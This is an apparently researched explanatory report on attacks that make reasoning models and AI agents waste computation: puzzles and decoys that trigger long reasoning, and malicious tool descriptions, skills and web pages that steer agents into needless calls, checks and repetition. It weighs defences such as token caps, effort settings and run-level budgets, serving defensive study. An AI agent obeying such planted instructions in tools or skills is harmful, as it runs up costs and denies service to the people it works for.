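Reasoning models often detect that a question is missing information. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) gave small and medium-sized reasoning models answerable and unanswerable questions. The models' reasoning was at least as long on the unanswerable ones, and probably longer. Yet the first quarter of that reasoning was enough to identify what was missing, so much of the rest may have been wasted. In a separate experiment, 83 people spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

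Non-reasoning versions of the same models showed no clear difference in response length between the two kinds of question, so the researchers attribute the difference to the training that turns a language model into a reasoning model. That seems plausible, because developers mostly train reasoning on problems with a known answer, where giving up never earns a reward.

In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the models they tested declined to answer only 18.6 to 41.4% of questions that lacked necessary information. Further training on such questions helped, but one version of Qwen3 still declined in only 63.6% of cases, even though it recognised that information was missing in 77.8%.

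More reasoning does not necessarily help either. The model-comparison site Arena reports on a test of 100 nonsense questions in which extended reasoning made most model families worse at spotting the nonsense. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models did far better than all others, which suggests that developers can train this skill.

Tsvilodub and colleagues penalised reasoning that continued after the model had worked out whether a question was missing information. Reasoning became 44% shorter on average, and the models declined unanswerable questions more reliably without getting worse at answerable ones. Gu, Li and colleagues taught models to state first whether a question has an answer and to stop at once if it does not. After this training, models that noticed missing information almost always declined to answer. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) also rewards a model for asking for the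 missing fact or for giving an answer conditional on it.

This kind of training is useful even without attacks, because people often leave things out of their questions by accident. It is unproven as a defence. The researchers tested it on ordinary unanswerable questions, not on ones an attacker had chosen to trigger long reasoning, and it puts no upper limit on how much a model can write.

### Valid puzzles and newer models

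A model that rejected every faulty question would still have to work on the hard ones. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SMTrap*, used only valid puzzles, each with exactly one solution. Some were Sudokus. The others were zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from a list of clues who lives in which house. A desktop computer could produce one in tens of seconds. The researchers also reran ReasoningBomb on the same models, which were newer than those in the original tests. These are average output tokens for four of the seven models:

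| Model | ReasoningBomb | Sudoku | Zebra puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2,491 | 28,942 | 31,029 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5,739 | 59,191 | 124,522 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14,388 | 32,392 | 28,663 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69,644 | 109,300 | 91,677 |

ReasoningBomb made GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 generate far fewer tokens than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had, but it made DeepSeek V4 Pro generate more than three times as many as DeepSeek-R1 had. These comparisons are rough because the two teams may have used different settings. Anyone who had tested Claude Opus 4.7 with ReasoningBomb alone would have concluded that it was fairly safe, but zebra puzzles made it generate more than 20 times as many tokens.

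Yang and colleagues do not report how much the models write for normal requests, so their results can't be used to calculate an amplification factor. The results give some support to the earlier idea that models write most when they can detect a mistake and go back. Trying out values, checking them and revising them made up 85% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning about Sudokus. Among Sudokus of the same size, those that required more backtracking took modestly more tokens, with GPT-5.5 writing about 27,000 for the harder ones and 21,000 for the easier ones. Token use depended mostly on the type of puzzle. When GPT-5.5 could hand the puzzles to an ordinary solving program, its token use fell by about 90%, but this only works for puzzles that the system recognises.

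No published test appears to cover the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. Even the most recent work relies partly on much weaker models. *Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, November 2026) reports outputs up to 31.5 times as long as normal on school maths problems, but that version of the attack needs full access to the model's internals, and the paper develops the attack's main ideas on R1-7b, a small open model. The newest models may well solve a Sudoku in far fewer tokens, which would make Sudokus a poor attack on them but would be little evidence about other puzzles.

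### What a cap leaves

An operator who cannot recognise questions that cause long reasoning can still cap the length of every response. This limits the computation each request uses, but requests that reach the cap can still take up most of the available computation.

Suppose that a normal request uses 2,000 tokens, that a malicious one always reaches a cap of 32,000, and that 10 of every 100 requests are malicious. The 90 normal requests use 180,000 tokens and the 10 malicious ones use 320,000, which is 64% of the total. Without the attack, 100 normal requests would have used 200,000 tokens, so the operator now needs 2.5 times as much computation to handle the same number of requests. In general, if a fraction $p$ of requests is malicious, a normal request uses $N$ tokens and a malicious one uses $L$, the malicious share of all tokens is

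$$\frac{pL}{pL + (1-p)N}$$

Liu and colleagues measured something similar in a simulation. They set up one server with eight graphics processors that answered one request at a time. Short factual questions served as the normal traffic, and ReasoningBomb puzzles replaced up to 10% of them. The table compares the formula with their results when 10% of requests were malicious:

| Cap (tokens) | Malicious share of tokens, illustrative figures | Malicious share of computing time, simulation |
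|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 18% | 27.4% |
| 8,000 | 31% | 43.0% |
| 16,000 | 47% | 57.2% |
| 32,000 | 64% | 64.3% |

The close match in the last row is partly luck, because two errors in the illustrative figures happen to cancel out under the highest cap. The figures assume that every malicious request reaches the cap, but in the simulation many probably finished earlier. They also assume that normal questions used 2,000 tokens, when they used fewer, probably closer to 1,200. The measured shares imply that a malicious request took 3.4 times as long as a normal one under the 4,000-token cap and 6.8 times as long under the 8,000-token cap. The time doubled with the cap, as expected if nearly every malicious response reached it, but going from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens added only about a third.

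Under the 32,000-token cap, malicious requests used 48.3% of the computing time when they replaced 5% of the requests, and 20.7% when they replaced 1%. The 1% result depends on a single puzzle among 100 requests, so another puzzle could have given a noticeably different figure.

The attack also slowed service for normal users. With 10% malicious traffic and the highest cap, the server answered 4.28 normal questions a minute instead of 8.52, a drop of 50%. A server that spends 64% of its time on the attack should answer about 64% fewer normal questions, and the paper does not explain why the drop was smaller. Chance may account for some of the difference, since the rate without any attack varied between 7.89 and 9.65 questions a minute across the four caps.

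Lowering the cap to 4,000 tokens reduces the computation the operator needs in the illustrative example from 2.5 to 1.1 times the normal amount. That cap might be generous for a service that answers short factual questions. But the ten models needed 11,926 tokens on average for a competition maths problem, so the same cap would cut off many useful answers to harder questions. Liu and colleagues consider such low caps impractical for reasoning models for this reason. Even if the cap were as low as the normal length, an attacker who sends a tenth of the requests would still use a tenth of the tokens.

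### Will falling prices solve the problem?

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, an attack that uses $1,000 of computation today would cost about $77 a year from now, so perhaps operators can wait until long reasoning is too cheap to worry about.

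This objection is serious when the harm is financial. Longer outputs offset only part of the saving from cheaper tokens. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the highest average for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 32,285 tokens, on an older attack called AutoDoS. The zebra puzzles drew 124,522 tokens from Claude Opus 4.7, about four times as many. Even if attacks kept lengthening outputs fourfold a year, a 13-fold fall in token prices would still cut the cost of each attacked request by about two-thirds.

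But Epoch AI's figure measures the cost of a fixed level of performance, not the price of a token, so it also falls when a newer model reaches the same score with less computation. An operator gets the whole saving only by staying at that level, and many will instead buy a stronger model and give it longer tasks, which require higher caps. If normal requests still averaged 2,000 tokens and the cap rose to 128,000, malicious requests could use 88% of the tokens while still making up 10% of requests.

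The objection is much weaker when the harm is a slow or unavailable service. If every token becomes 13 times cheaper, the cost of normal and malicious requests falls equally, so the attacker's share stays at 64%. During an attack, the operator is also limited to the machines already running and any it can rent at short notice. Cheaper computation then helps only if the operator has spent some of the savings on spare capacity, which it is constantly tempted to fill with paying customers.

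## Token caps, effort settings and thinking budgets

Most applications use a reasoning model rented from a provider, so their developers can't add machines during an attack, but they can limit each request. A *hard cap* is a limit that the serving software enforces whatever the model does. A *soft limit* is an instruction, a setting or a kind of training that makes the model tend to write less, with no guaranteed maximum. Both reduce the bill on ordinary traffic, but only a hard cap limits the output reliably when someone has chosen the input to make the model write as much as possible.

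### What developers can set for one request

The main hard cap is the maximum number of output tokens. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Steering thinking* explains that this cap covers both the reasoning and the answer, and that Claude models never generate past it. OpenAI's cap also covers reasoning tokens, the visible answer and some hidden formatting tokens. Google advises developers who want a long reply from its Gemini models to limit the reasoning so that more of the output is left for the reply, which implies that Gemini's reasoning and reply also share one cap.

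A token cap can stop an OverThink decoy only if it counts hidden reasoning, because the decoy lengthens the reasoning but not the visible answer.

All three companies also offer a setting for how much the model should reason, which OpenAI and Anthropic call effort and Google calls the thinking level. The setting is a soft limit. Anthropic's *Effort* describes it as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget" and adds that Claude still thinks about sufficiently difficult problems at the lower levels. Many attackers send such problems. Google warns that even its "minimal" level does not guarantee that reasoning is off. Developers can't switch reasoning off on some of the strongest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

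In Anthropic's models, effort is a soft limit partly because the software writes the chosen level into the prompt, where other text can counteract it. The model has presumably learned from training how to respond to the level. Anthropic notes that a sentence in the user's message can encourage or suppress thinking for that turn, so whoever writes the message has some influence over the behaviour the developer is trying to limit. Lower effort still helps, and in the OverThink tests it cut o1's reasoning about a decoy by roughly a third.

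A *thinking budget* sets a number of reasoning tokens instead of an effort level. Google introduced one with Gemini 2.5 and set the maximum for the Pro model at 32,768 tokens. Google warns that the model may exceed its budget, depending on the prompt. Anthropic used to offer a budget too. In October 2025, an example of Anthropic's *extended thinking* allowed 16,000 output tokens in total and at most 10,000 for thinking, which left at least 6,000 for the reply.

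Google and Anthropic have since moved from thinking budgets towards levels of reasoning effort. Google recommends levels for Gemini 3 and later models, and Anthropic now tells developers that they don't set a thinking budget. This removes a useful protection, because when the only numeric limit covers both thinking and the answer, an input that triggers long reasoning can use up the whole allowance before the model starts its answer.

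Developers can also set a timeout, after which the application stops waiting. This doesn't necessarily limit the bill, because the provider may keep generating tokens, and charging for them, unless it cancels the request when the caller disconnects. A timeout can also be much stricter than a token cap. In *Gpt-5.6*, a July 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user who had timed 715 requests reported speeds of 60 to 92 reasoning tokens a second. At those speeds, a one-minute timeout allows about 3,600 to 5,500 tokens, while a response that fills a 128,000-token cap takes 23 to 36 minutes.

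| Setting | Kind of limit | Does it cover hidden reasoning? | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum output tokens (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Hard | Yes, together with the answer | The response stops, perhaps before any answer, and the caller pays for the tokens generated |
| Effort or thinking level (all three) | Soft | It influences it | There is no number to reach |
| Thinking budget (Google, mainly Gemini 2.5) | Soft | Yes, and nothing else | The model may go over, and the caller pays for the excess |
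| Timeout (set by the application) | Hard, for waiting time only | Indirectly | The application gets part of a response or none, and may still pay |

### Paying for an answer that never arrives

When a response reaches OpenAI's cap, the caller receives it with the status "incomplete". OpenAI warns that this can happen before the model has written any visible text, in which case the caller still pays for the input and the reasoning. All three providers charge for the full reasoning even if the caller sees only a summary of it.

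Anthropic reports a response cut off by a token cap as a success. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* says developers should always check the response field that gives the reason the model stopped. A program that doesn't check it may treat an incomplete answer as complete. If the cap interrupts a tool call, the developer has to resend the request with a higher cap.

The token cap limits how much one response can cost. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $30 per million output tokens in July 2026. At that price, a normal response of 2,000 tokens costs 6 cents, one that fills a 25,000-token cap costs 75 cents, and one that fills a 128,000-token cap costs $3.84. An attacker could therefore multiply the output cost by at most 12.5 under the lower cap and 64 under the higher one.

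Those caps come from the providers' advice. OpenAI recommends that developers reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and answers when they start experimenting. For coding agents that use Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic recommends the model's maximum of 128,000. A coding agent's normal responses may well be longer than 2,000 tokens, which would make the factor smaller than 64. But a developer who copies a generous cap into a simple support chatbot lets strangers make it generate far more tokens than it needs.

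When responses keep hitting the cap, Anthropic suggests raising it if the answers needed the reasoning, or lowering the effort if the model was overthinking. Raising the cap is the wrong choice during an attack, but hard questions and malicious ones both produce cut-off responses, so a program that raises the cap automatically will use more tokens on both. Continuing a cut-off answer has a similar effect. Anthropic's sample code for this sends up to three requests capped at 4,096 tokens each, for a maximum of 12,288 output tokens. A per-request cap doesn't limit the total unless the number of requests is also limited, and this is a bigger problem for agents.

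A token cap limits spending only if the provider counts the tokens correctly. In the *Gpt-5.6* thread, one user sent the same request to GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with a cap of 4,096 tokens. Both models stopped after 4,096 reasoning tokens without answering. OpenAI recorded 4,096 output tokens for GPT-5.5 and charged about 12 cents, but recorded 18,586 for GPT-5.6 Sol and charged about 56 cents. Another user set a cap of 16,384 on the related model GPT-5.6 Luna and found 273,250 output tokens recorded.

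The users worked out a likely cause. GPT-5.6 produces its reasoning in pieces of about 512 tokens, and the accounting software seemed to add the running total again after every piece, when it should have added only the new tokens. For a cut-off response with $R$ reasoning tokens, the recorded number would then be

$$512\left(1 + 2 + \cdots + \frac{R}{512}\right) = \frac{R^2}{1024} + \frac{R}{2}$$

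This gives 18,432 tokens for the first case and 270,336 for the second, both within about 1% of the recorded figures. If the users were right, the bill grew with the square of the amount of reasoning, like the number of comparisons in an overloaded hash bucket. OpenAI staff escalated the reports, but by late July they had not confirmed the cause in the thread.

### Four levels of guarantee

Gu and colleagues rank the controls on reasoning by what each can promise:

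| Control | Example | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced termination | Maximum output tokens | An upper limit that the operator chooses |
| Statistically controlled stopping | Conformal Thinking | A statistical guarantee, under stated assumptions |
| Learned length control | CoT-Valve | None, but shorter reasoning in tests |
| Prompt instructions | TALE | None, since the model may exceed the requested length |

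Enforced termination is the simplest of these controls. The software that runs the decoding loop counts tokens and stops the loop at the cap. This works without interpreting the text, detecting an attack or relying on the model to end its own output. Gu and colleagues mention an attack that tampers with a model's weights so that it never produces the token that ends its output, but an external cap stops even that model.

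*Conformal Thinking* (Gu et al., 2026) treats choosing a budget as choosing an acceptable level of risk. Its system stops the model once the model is confident enough, or when further reasoning seems unlikely to help. The required level of confidence still has to be chosen.

Conformal risk control, a general method for setting such thresholds, answers it with data. The developer takes $n$ calibration questions with known answers and chooses a tolerable error rate $\alpha$. For each possible threshold, the developer counts the number of questions $e$ that the model gets wrong when it stops there. The method then picks the threshold that stops earliest while satisfying

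$$\frac{e + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

With 999 calibration questions and a tolerable error rate of 5%, the threshold may cause up to 49 errors. If new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions, the average error rate on them will be at most 5%. (The proof also assumes that stopping later never adds errors.)

A conformal guarantee assumes that questions resemble a random draw from normal traffic, and an attacker's questions do not. The guarantee averages over the questions, which the attacker controls, whereas universal hashing avoids this problem by averaging over a secret seed. The conformal method also limits errors rather than tokens, so a system that uses it still needs a hard token cap for questions on which the model never becomes confident.

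CoT-Valve makes a model's reasoning longer or shorter by shifting the model's weights along a single direction, using a small add-on with adjustable strength. On GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, it cut the average reasoning from 741 to 225 tokens, while accuracy fell by less than 0.2%. A user can't remove this control by rewording a prompt. But the reduction is an average over ordinary problems, and the method sets no upper limit, so the shortened model could still write 20,000 tokens about a problem its developers never tried.

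TALE estimates a token budget from the question's difficulty and writes it into the prompt. Concise CoT only tells the model to reason concisely, which cut response length by about 48% with a negligible loss of accuracy on tasks other than maths. These prompt-only methods are easy to adopt because they work on any model that accepts instructions. They are weak defences because the model may exceed the requested length, and an attacker who controls the prompt can delete or change the instruction.

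The providers' effort settings seem to fall near the bottom of this ranking, between learned control and a prompt instruction. Their one advantage over an ordinary instruction is that the application sets the level and its users can't delete it.

Gu and colleagues found no evidence that the soft methods withstand an attacker who adapts to them. Researchers developed most of these methods to save money on normal requests, and tested them on such requests.

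### Limiting the work or only the results

A hard cap protects a system only if it limits the work the attacker is trying to increase. Gu and colleagues distinguish *admission caps*, which limit what enters a compute-heavy stage, from *emission caps*, which limit the results that leave it. Their clearest example comes from object detectors, which find cars and pedestrians in camera images. A detector first proposes many overlapping boxes, then removes duplicates by comparing the boxes, in the worst case every pair.

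One attack in the survey raised the number of boxes entering the stage that compares them from 101 to about 19,000, which increased the number of pairs from about 5,000 to 180 million. A common detector has a setting for the maximum number of objects it reports, but lowering it does not reduce the comparisons, because the software applies the limit after it has finished comparing boxes. In one study, lowering the limit from 300 to 10 cut the number of reported objects under four different attacks from between 152 and 300 to between 6 and 8. This looked like an excellent defence, but it protects only the later stages, which receive fewer objects.

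The next stage, tracking, follows each object from one video frame to the next. A defence called TrackShield limits the number of objects before the tracker compares them, and this limit alone cut the tracking delay during an attack from 139.9 to 12.6 milliseconds. With a different tracker, a slow step ran before the limit applied, and it took up 10.85 of the 10.94 seconds spent on tracking during the attack.

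When a language model writes text, a cap on output tokens also caps the rounds of computation, because each token takes one round and the software can stop after any round. An operator therefore doesn't have to look inside the model to find where to put the cap.

An output cap does not limit the work of processing the prompt, so a service that accepts long documents needs a separate limit on input. If a system generates several attempts and returns only one, a cap on the returned answer would also not limit the work spent on the others. OpenAI's pro mode does more work to produce each answer and bills for all of that work.

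### What a cap cuts off

A cap applies to malicious and legitimate requests alike, so an attacker can't evade it by making a malicious request look legitimate, as he can with a detector if he tries enough variations. As Gu and colleagues point out, the drawback is that a cap also restricts legitimate requests that need more than it allows. The extent of that harm depends on where the operator sets the cap, not on how hard the attacker works.

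A cap is easier to set when the workload has a plausible maximum, such as the number of cars in a street scene. Reasoning has no such maximum, and nobody knows beforehand how much the next legitimate question will need. OpenAI gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem.

Suppose an application receives 10,000 legitimate requests a day and sets its token cap at a length that 99% of them stay under. The cap will cut off 100 requests a day. These will tend to be the hardest questions, so the cap mainly harms the users who most needed a reasoning model. The application also pays the most for these requests, because each one uses its full allowance, and it may get no answer in return. Some would have finished under the cap on another run, because lengths vary by chance.

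An operator who controls the decoding loop can soften the effect of a token cap by making the model answer when it reaches the cap. Muennighoff and colleagues introduced an early example, *budget forcing*, in the 2025 paper *s1*. When the reasoning reaches its limit, the software inserts the marker that normally ends it, and the model has to answer with whatever it has worked out so far. The software can also hold back the marker so that the model keeps reasoning. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, extending the reasoning this way raised accuracy from 50% to 57%, or two more correct answers.

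A smaller budget reduces accuracy more on some tasks than on others. On school maths, CoT-Valve removed most of the reasoning with almost no loss of accuracy. On harder questions, too little reasoning can reduce accuracy sharply. EvoLink, a company that sells access to AI models, tested Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash on 15 such questions. The model answered 2 correctly at the minimal thinking level, 10 at low, 10 at medium and 8 at high. In such a small test, the drop from 10 to 8 could easily be chance, but the jump from 2 to 10 probably isn't.

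Anthropic gives similar advice about its own models, presumably based on much more data. It reports that the "high" level provides most of the gain in capability for Claude Fable 5.2, and gains above that level are uneven. It also warns that the top level can lead Claude Opus 4.7 to overthink some tasks.

Accuracy seems to rise steeply with the first stretch of reasoning and then level off, at a point that varies with the task. A cap on the flat part of the curve may still do more harm than the curve suggests, for two reasons. First, an average can hide the damage, since a loss of one percentage point may consist entirely of hard questions that the model can no longer answer. Second, most of these measurements come from effort levels and similar soft controls, which lead the model to reason more briefly but still finish. A cap cuts off reasoning that would have run longer, so a cap at 5,000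 tokens could reduce accuracy much more than an effort level that averages 5,000.

Because of this difference, it makes sense to use soft and hard limits together. A lower effort level guarantees nothing by itself, but if it shortens normal responses without hurting their quality, the operator can also lower the hard cap without cutting off more legitimate requests. Anthropic's *Task budgets* recommends a similar combination for agents, with an advisory budget for the whole task and a hard cap on each request.

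A model working under a tight cap may also finish in time with a poor answer. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) separates the problem of finishing within the budget from that of deciding whether to show the answer. Its method, Tail-CRC, withholds the final answer if the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens are too low. It sets the threshold by conformal risk control, which keeps the share of requests that get a wrong answer below a chosen rate on average. Tail-CRC needs only one line of reasoning, while a related method combines several, and this matters when the budget is meant to save computation. The guarantee again holds only for questions like those in the calibration set.

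A maths tutor can withhold a doubtful answer because the user can ask again or look elsewhere. Other applications must act even without a reliable answer, just as a firewall must allow or block a request when its regular expression times out. A safety check with a capped budget therefore needs a safe default for when it reaches the cap without a verdict.

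## Agents and tools: costs that add up across many calls

An agent usually needs several calls to the model to finish a task. To find out why a program crashes, for example, it may read an error log, open a file, run a test and then try something else. Each step takes another call, and a per-request cap applies to each call separately. With a cap of 4,000 output tokens, an agent that makes 20 calls can write up to 80,000 tokens, and the total has no limit if the agent never stops.

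Input often makes up more of the bill than output, because the prompt for each call includes the instructions, what the model has written so far and what the tools have returned. Whether the agent's software resends this text or the provider stores it and adds it to the prompt, the model processes it again and the provider charges for it.

### Rereading the history

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give a formula for this. If the first call reads $P$ tokens and each call adds $T$ tokens to the history, then $N$ calls read a total of

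$$N P + \frac{N(N-1)}{2}\, T$$

Suppose the first prompt is 1,000 tokens long and each of 20 calls adds 2,000 tokens to the history. The model processes 1,000 tokens on the first call, 3,000 on the second and 39,000 on the last. The total is 400,000 tokens, although only 39,000 of them are distinct text. With 40 calls the total is 1.6 million, four times as much. The total grows roughly with the square of the number of calls, as the number of comparisons does when many keys are inserted into the same hash bucket.

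Providers often cache text they have recently processed and charge less when it is sent again. If repeated text cost a tenth of the normal price, the 20 calls would cost the same as about 75,000 full-price tokens, and the 40 calls the same as about 227,000. The discount removes most of the cost in this example, but doubling the number of calls still about triples the bill.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect by running the same tasks while keeping, deleting or summarising old tool results. After cache discounts, keeping the results in full cost 21 to 36% more on average than deleting or summarising them. That is much less than the example suggests, presumably because the tasks were short. But deleting results can make agents fail when they need those results later. On 12 tasks of this kind, agents using either of two providers succeeded only twice when the software deleted old results.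 When it replaced them with short summaries, agents succeeded 10 times with one provider and 11 with the other.

The same paper tested malicious tools that return padded results. Its headline figure, an amplification of 14,293 times, is a session's total input tokens divided by those of its first call. The harmless 20-call example already scores 400 by that measure. The paper's prices are more informative. The median attacked session cost 71.5 cents, about 50 times the 1.4 cents of the median normal session, although only nine of the normal sessions had a price.

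### Tools that lengthen the task

Agents often use tools run by third parties. Many connect to them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which a remote server describes its tools to the model and returns their results. The server's operator therefore writes some of the text in the agent's history.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, studied what a malicious operator could do with that text alone. They altered the descriptions and messages that the model sees, but left the tools' functions and final results unchanged. The agents then called the same tool several times and wrote a great deal on each call before they got the result they needed. These are some of the average output tokens per query on two public collections of tool-use tasks, ToolBench and BFCL:

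| Model and tasks | Normal | Under attack | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, BFCL | 87 | 57,255 | 658 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, ToolBench | 260 | 81,830 | 315 |
| Qwen3 32B, BFCL | 770 | 67,585 | 88 |
| Seed 32B, ToolBench | 1,298 | 85,037 | 66 |

The headline factor of 658 comes from the model with the shortest normal output. Across all six models, attacked queries used between about 57,000 and 90,000 tokens, so the factor depends mostly on the normal output length, as it did with OverThink. The paper calls the factor an increase in cost, but it counts only output tokens. The energy measurements suggest that the attack also greatly increased computation. With Mistral Large on BFCL, energy use rose 535-fold.

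Most tasks still succeeded. In the case with the factor of 658, 78% of attacked queries both ran long and ended with a correct answer, compared with a normal success rate of 84%.

Each call had a cap of 16,384 output tokens, and adapted OverThink decoys that acted on a single call averaged at most about 13,000. The tool attack had a budget of six tool calls and used between 58% and 92% of the about 98,000 tokens that six capped responses can hold. The cap held on every call, but the total number of tokens it allowed grew with the number of calls.

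Zhou and colleagues ran the tests in a simulator, with canned tool results and tasks that normally need one tool call. Few agent tasks are that small. If a task normally took 20,000 output tokens, adding 57,000 to 90,000 would multiply its output by only about 4 to 5.5.

### Skills for coding agents

Tests on coding agents found factors of roughly that size. These agents can load *skills*, which are packages of instructions and sometimes scripts for a particular kind of work. People share skills through public collections, so a user may install one that a stranger wrote.

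Zheng and Chen (2026), in *SKILLBLOAT*, rewrote 50 real skills to make agents do unnecessary checking, reporting and repetition, and ran each on one matching task. The table gives their results for total tokens, including input:

| Agent and model | Average best increase | Median | Tasks completed normally | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, GLM-5 | 5.42× | 4.02× | 90% | 92% |
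| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 6.01× | 4.36× | 94% | 88% |
| Claude Code, GLM-4.7-Flash | 9.31× | 4.89× | 76% | 80% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 Mini | 10.15× | 6.10× | 86% | 92% |

"Best" here means best for the attacker. For each task, Zheng and Chen tried about 20 altered skills and kept the run that used the most tokens, while the baseline was an average of three normal runs. Picking the largest of about 20 runs exaggerates the effect, because agents' token use varies by chance. This is less of a concern because ten of the selected skills, when tested on new inputs, kept an average of 92% of their original effect.

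In one task, Codex with GPT-5.5 had to sort the entries of a meditation log into four categories. With the original skill, it ran 3 commands and used about 38,000 tokens, which cost $0.21. With the altered skill, it ran 28 commands, made 10 file edits and used just over a million tokens, which cost $5.41. The prices of $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens imply that only about 14,000 of the million tokens were output, so input accounted for most of the cost.

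This task was cheap, and costs tend to rise by a large factor on cheap tasks. Across all 50 tasks, the cost with GPT-5.5 rose from $133.34 to $464.31, a factor of 3.5. For a mix of small and large tasks, the factor should be closer to 3.5 than to 6.

Zheng and Chen also tested a defence that capped each run's total output at twice the normal amount for that task. Total token use fell to between 1.24 and 1.39 times normal. The cap also limited input, because a run that reaches it makes no further calls. But the agents completed only 48 to 68% of the attacked tasks, compared with 80 to 92% without the cap.

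The test does not measure how often the cap would interrupt a harmless run, which would use half of the cap on average. It does show that when there is a budget, an attack that would otherwise run up the bill can instead stop the agent from finishing its task. A real operator would also find the cap harder to set, since nobody knows in advance how much output a new task normally takes.

### A complete installation

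*Clawdrain* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) installed a malicious skill in a full copy of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, and ran the agent on commercial models. At the strongest setting, the list price of a request rose from 1.9 to 28.6 cents with Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 0.8 to 2.3 cents with DeepSeek V4 Flash, and from 18.7 to 101 cents with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Across all settings, input tokens grew by factors of about 3 to 16.

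Gemini never averaged more than about 1,300 output tokens, because the models could write short scripts to produce the long text that the skill demanded. The runs were still expensive, but for a different reason than in the simulator: the models had to make extra calls and reread OpenClaw's instructions, its list of installed skills and the history on each one.

Dong and colleagues describe their costs as upper bounds because the list prices they used leave out cache discounts. If repeated text cost a tenth of the list price, Gemini's input would still cost about 16 times as much as it would without the attack, because the attack barely changed the share of repeated text. Claude's input would cost about 3.1 times as much, down from 5.1 times at list prices.

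Claude's most expensive runs also failed to return the expected answer. Counting only successful attacks would leave out these runs, although the user pays for them too.

In *OTora*, Li, Mu and colleagues (2026) used decoys like OverThink's against agents that shop, handle email and operate a computer. After opening the attacker's page, a shopping agent based on Llama 3.1 70B took 325 seconds to finish instead of 30 and wrote 9.7 times as many reasoning tokens, though its accuracy stayed at about 95%. The effect continued after the agent left the page because the page's text stayed in its history and influenced later steps.

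Getting the agent to open the page was harder. This worked 39 to 58% of the time with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which the researchers could access only through their public interfaces. Those models are several generations old, and newer ones may be more or less likely to open such a page.

### Loops that nobody intended

An agent can also run up a bill without an attacker. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the code of 6,549 public agent projects for loops that could keep calling a model or a tool with no effective limit. Their program flagged 74 cases, and they confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects, by reading the code.

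That is under 1% of the projects, but the search covered only Python code and loops visible in it. The 68 cases included 17 retry loops, 16 loops of repeated tool calls and 14 conversations between agents with no limit on the number of turns. In one sample assistant published by NVIDIA, the code responded to an empty answer by adding a request for "a real output" to the history and calling the model again. If the model kept returning empty answers, the program would keep calling it with a longer history each time.

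These flaws in code are not evidence that anyone lost money. Hou and colleagues cite blog posts and user reports as evidence that such loops also happen in deployed agents, but the attacks on agents described above are all researchers' experiments. Those experiments show what a malicious tool or skill can do, but not how many people have been billed because of one.

An operator cannot tell from a large bill alone what kind of problem caused it. The apparent counting error in OpenAI's GPT-5.6, for example, inflated charges without any extra computation. To distinguish an accidental loop from an attack, the operator has to find out what kept the agent going. A program that retries forever after a genuine tool error has a bug, and someone who supplies the error on purpose is exploiting that same bug. Hou and colleagues point out that an ordinary user's prompt or document may be enough to set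 off such a loop, so one fix can deal with both accidents and attacks.

### What the usual limits count

Most agent frameworks, the software libraries that developers use to build agents, already have some kind of limit. LangChain and CrewAI have a maximum number of iterations, LangGraph has a recursion limit, and OpenAI's Agents SDK stops with an error after a maximum number of turns. These limits differ from a token or spending limit in what they leave open:

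| Limit | What it controls | What can still grow |
|---|---|---|
| Turns or iterations | Rounds of the agent's loop | The tokens used in each round |
| Tool calls | Requests to tools | Reasoning between requests, and the size of the results |
| Tokens for the whole task | All reading and writing, if it counts both | The price, if the agent can switch to a dearer model |
| Spending for the whole task | Money | The cost of the last call, if the software checks only afterwards |

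A turn limit gives a guaranteed maximum only in combination with other limits. Suppose an agent may make $N$ calls, each call may write at most $L$ tokens, and the software cuts off tool results at $R$ tokens per call. If nothing else enters the history, the total input is at most

$$N P + \frac{N(N-1)}{2}\,(L + R)$$

With 20 calls, a first prompt of 1,000 tokens, and 4,000 output tokens and 16,000 tokens of tool results per call, this comes to 3.82 million tokens. The example at the start of this section also had 20 calls but used 400,000 tokens, so a developer who watched only the number of turns would see no difference.

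The limit also has to cover any outer program that restarts the agent. Hou and colleagues describe cases in which an outer program keeps restarting an agent, but only the agent has a turn limit. If that limit is 10 turns and the outer program runs the agent 50 times, the task can take 500 turns. A *run-level budget* avoids this by setting one limit for the whole task, including retries and any other agents involved. Anthropic's task budgets do this only as a soft limit.

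Zhou and colleagues tried token caps and tool-call limits for the whole session. Both kept the cost below the chosen maximum, but the attack usually still worked and used up much of what the limits allowed. The limits therefore fail as a way to detect attacks, but they work reasonably well for an operator who mainly wants to avoid an enormous bill.

Setting the limit is harder. Li and colleagues argue that a strict budget cuts off legitimate long tasks, while a generous one lets an attacker add a little work to each of many steps. Zhang and colleagues found evidence that strict budgets cut off legitimate work when they tested Mistral's Small 4 model on 24 tasks. The agent completed 13 tasks with a fixed limit of 10 cents, and 22 with a budget that released more money once the controlling software had verified progress.

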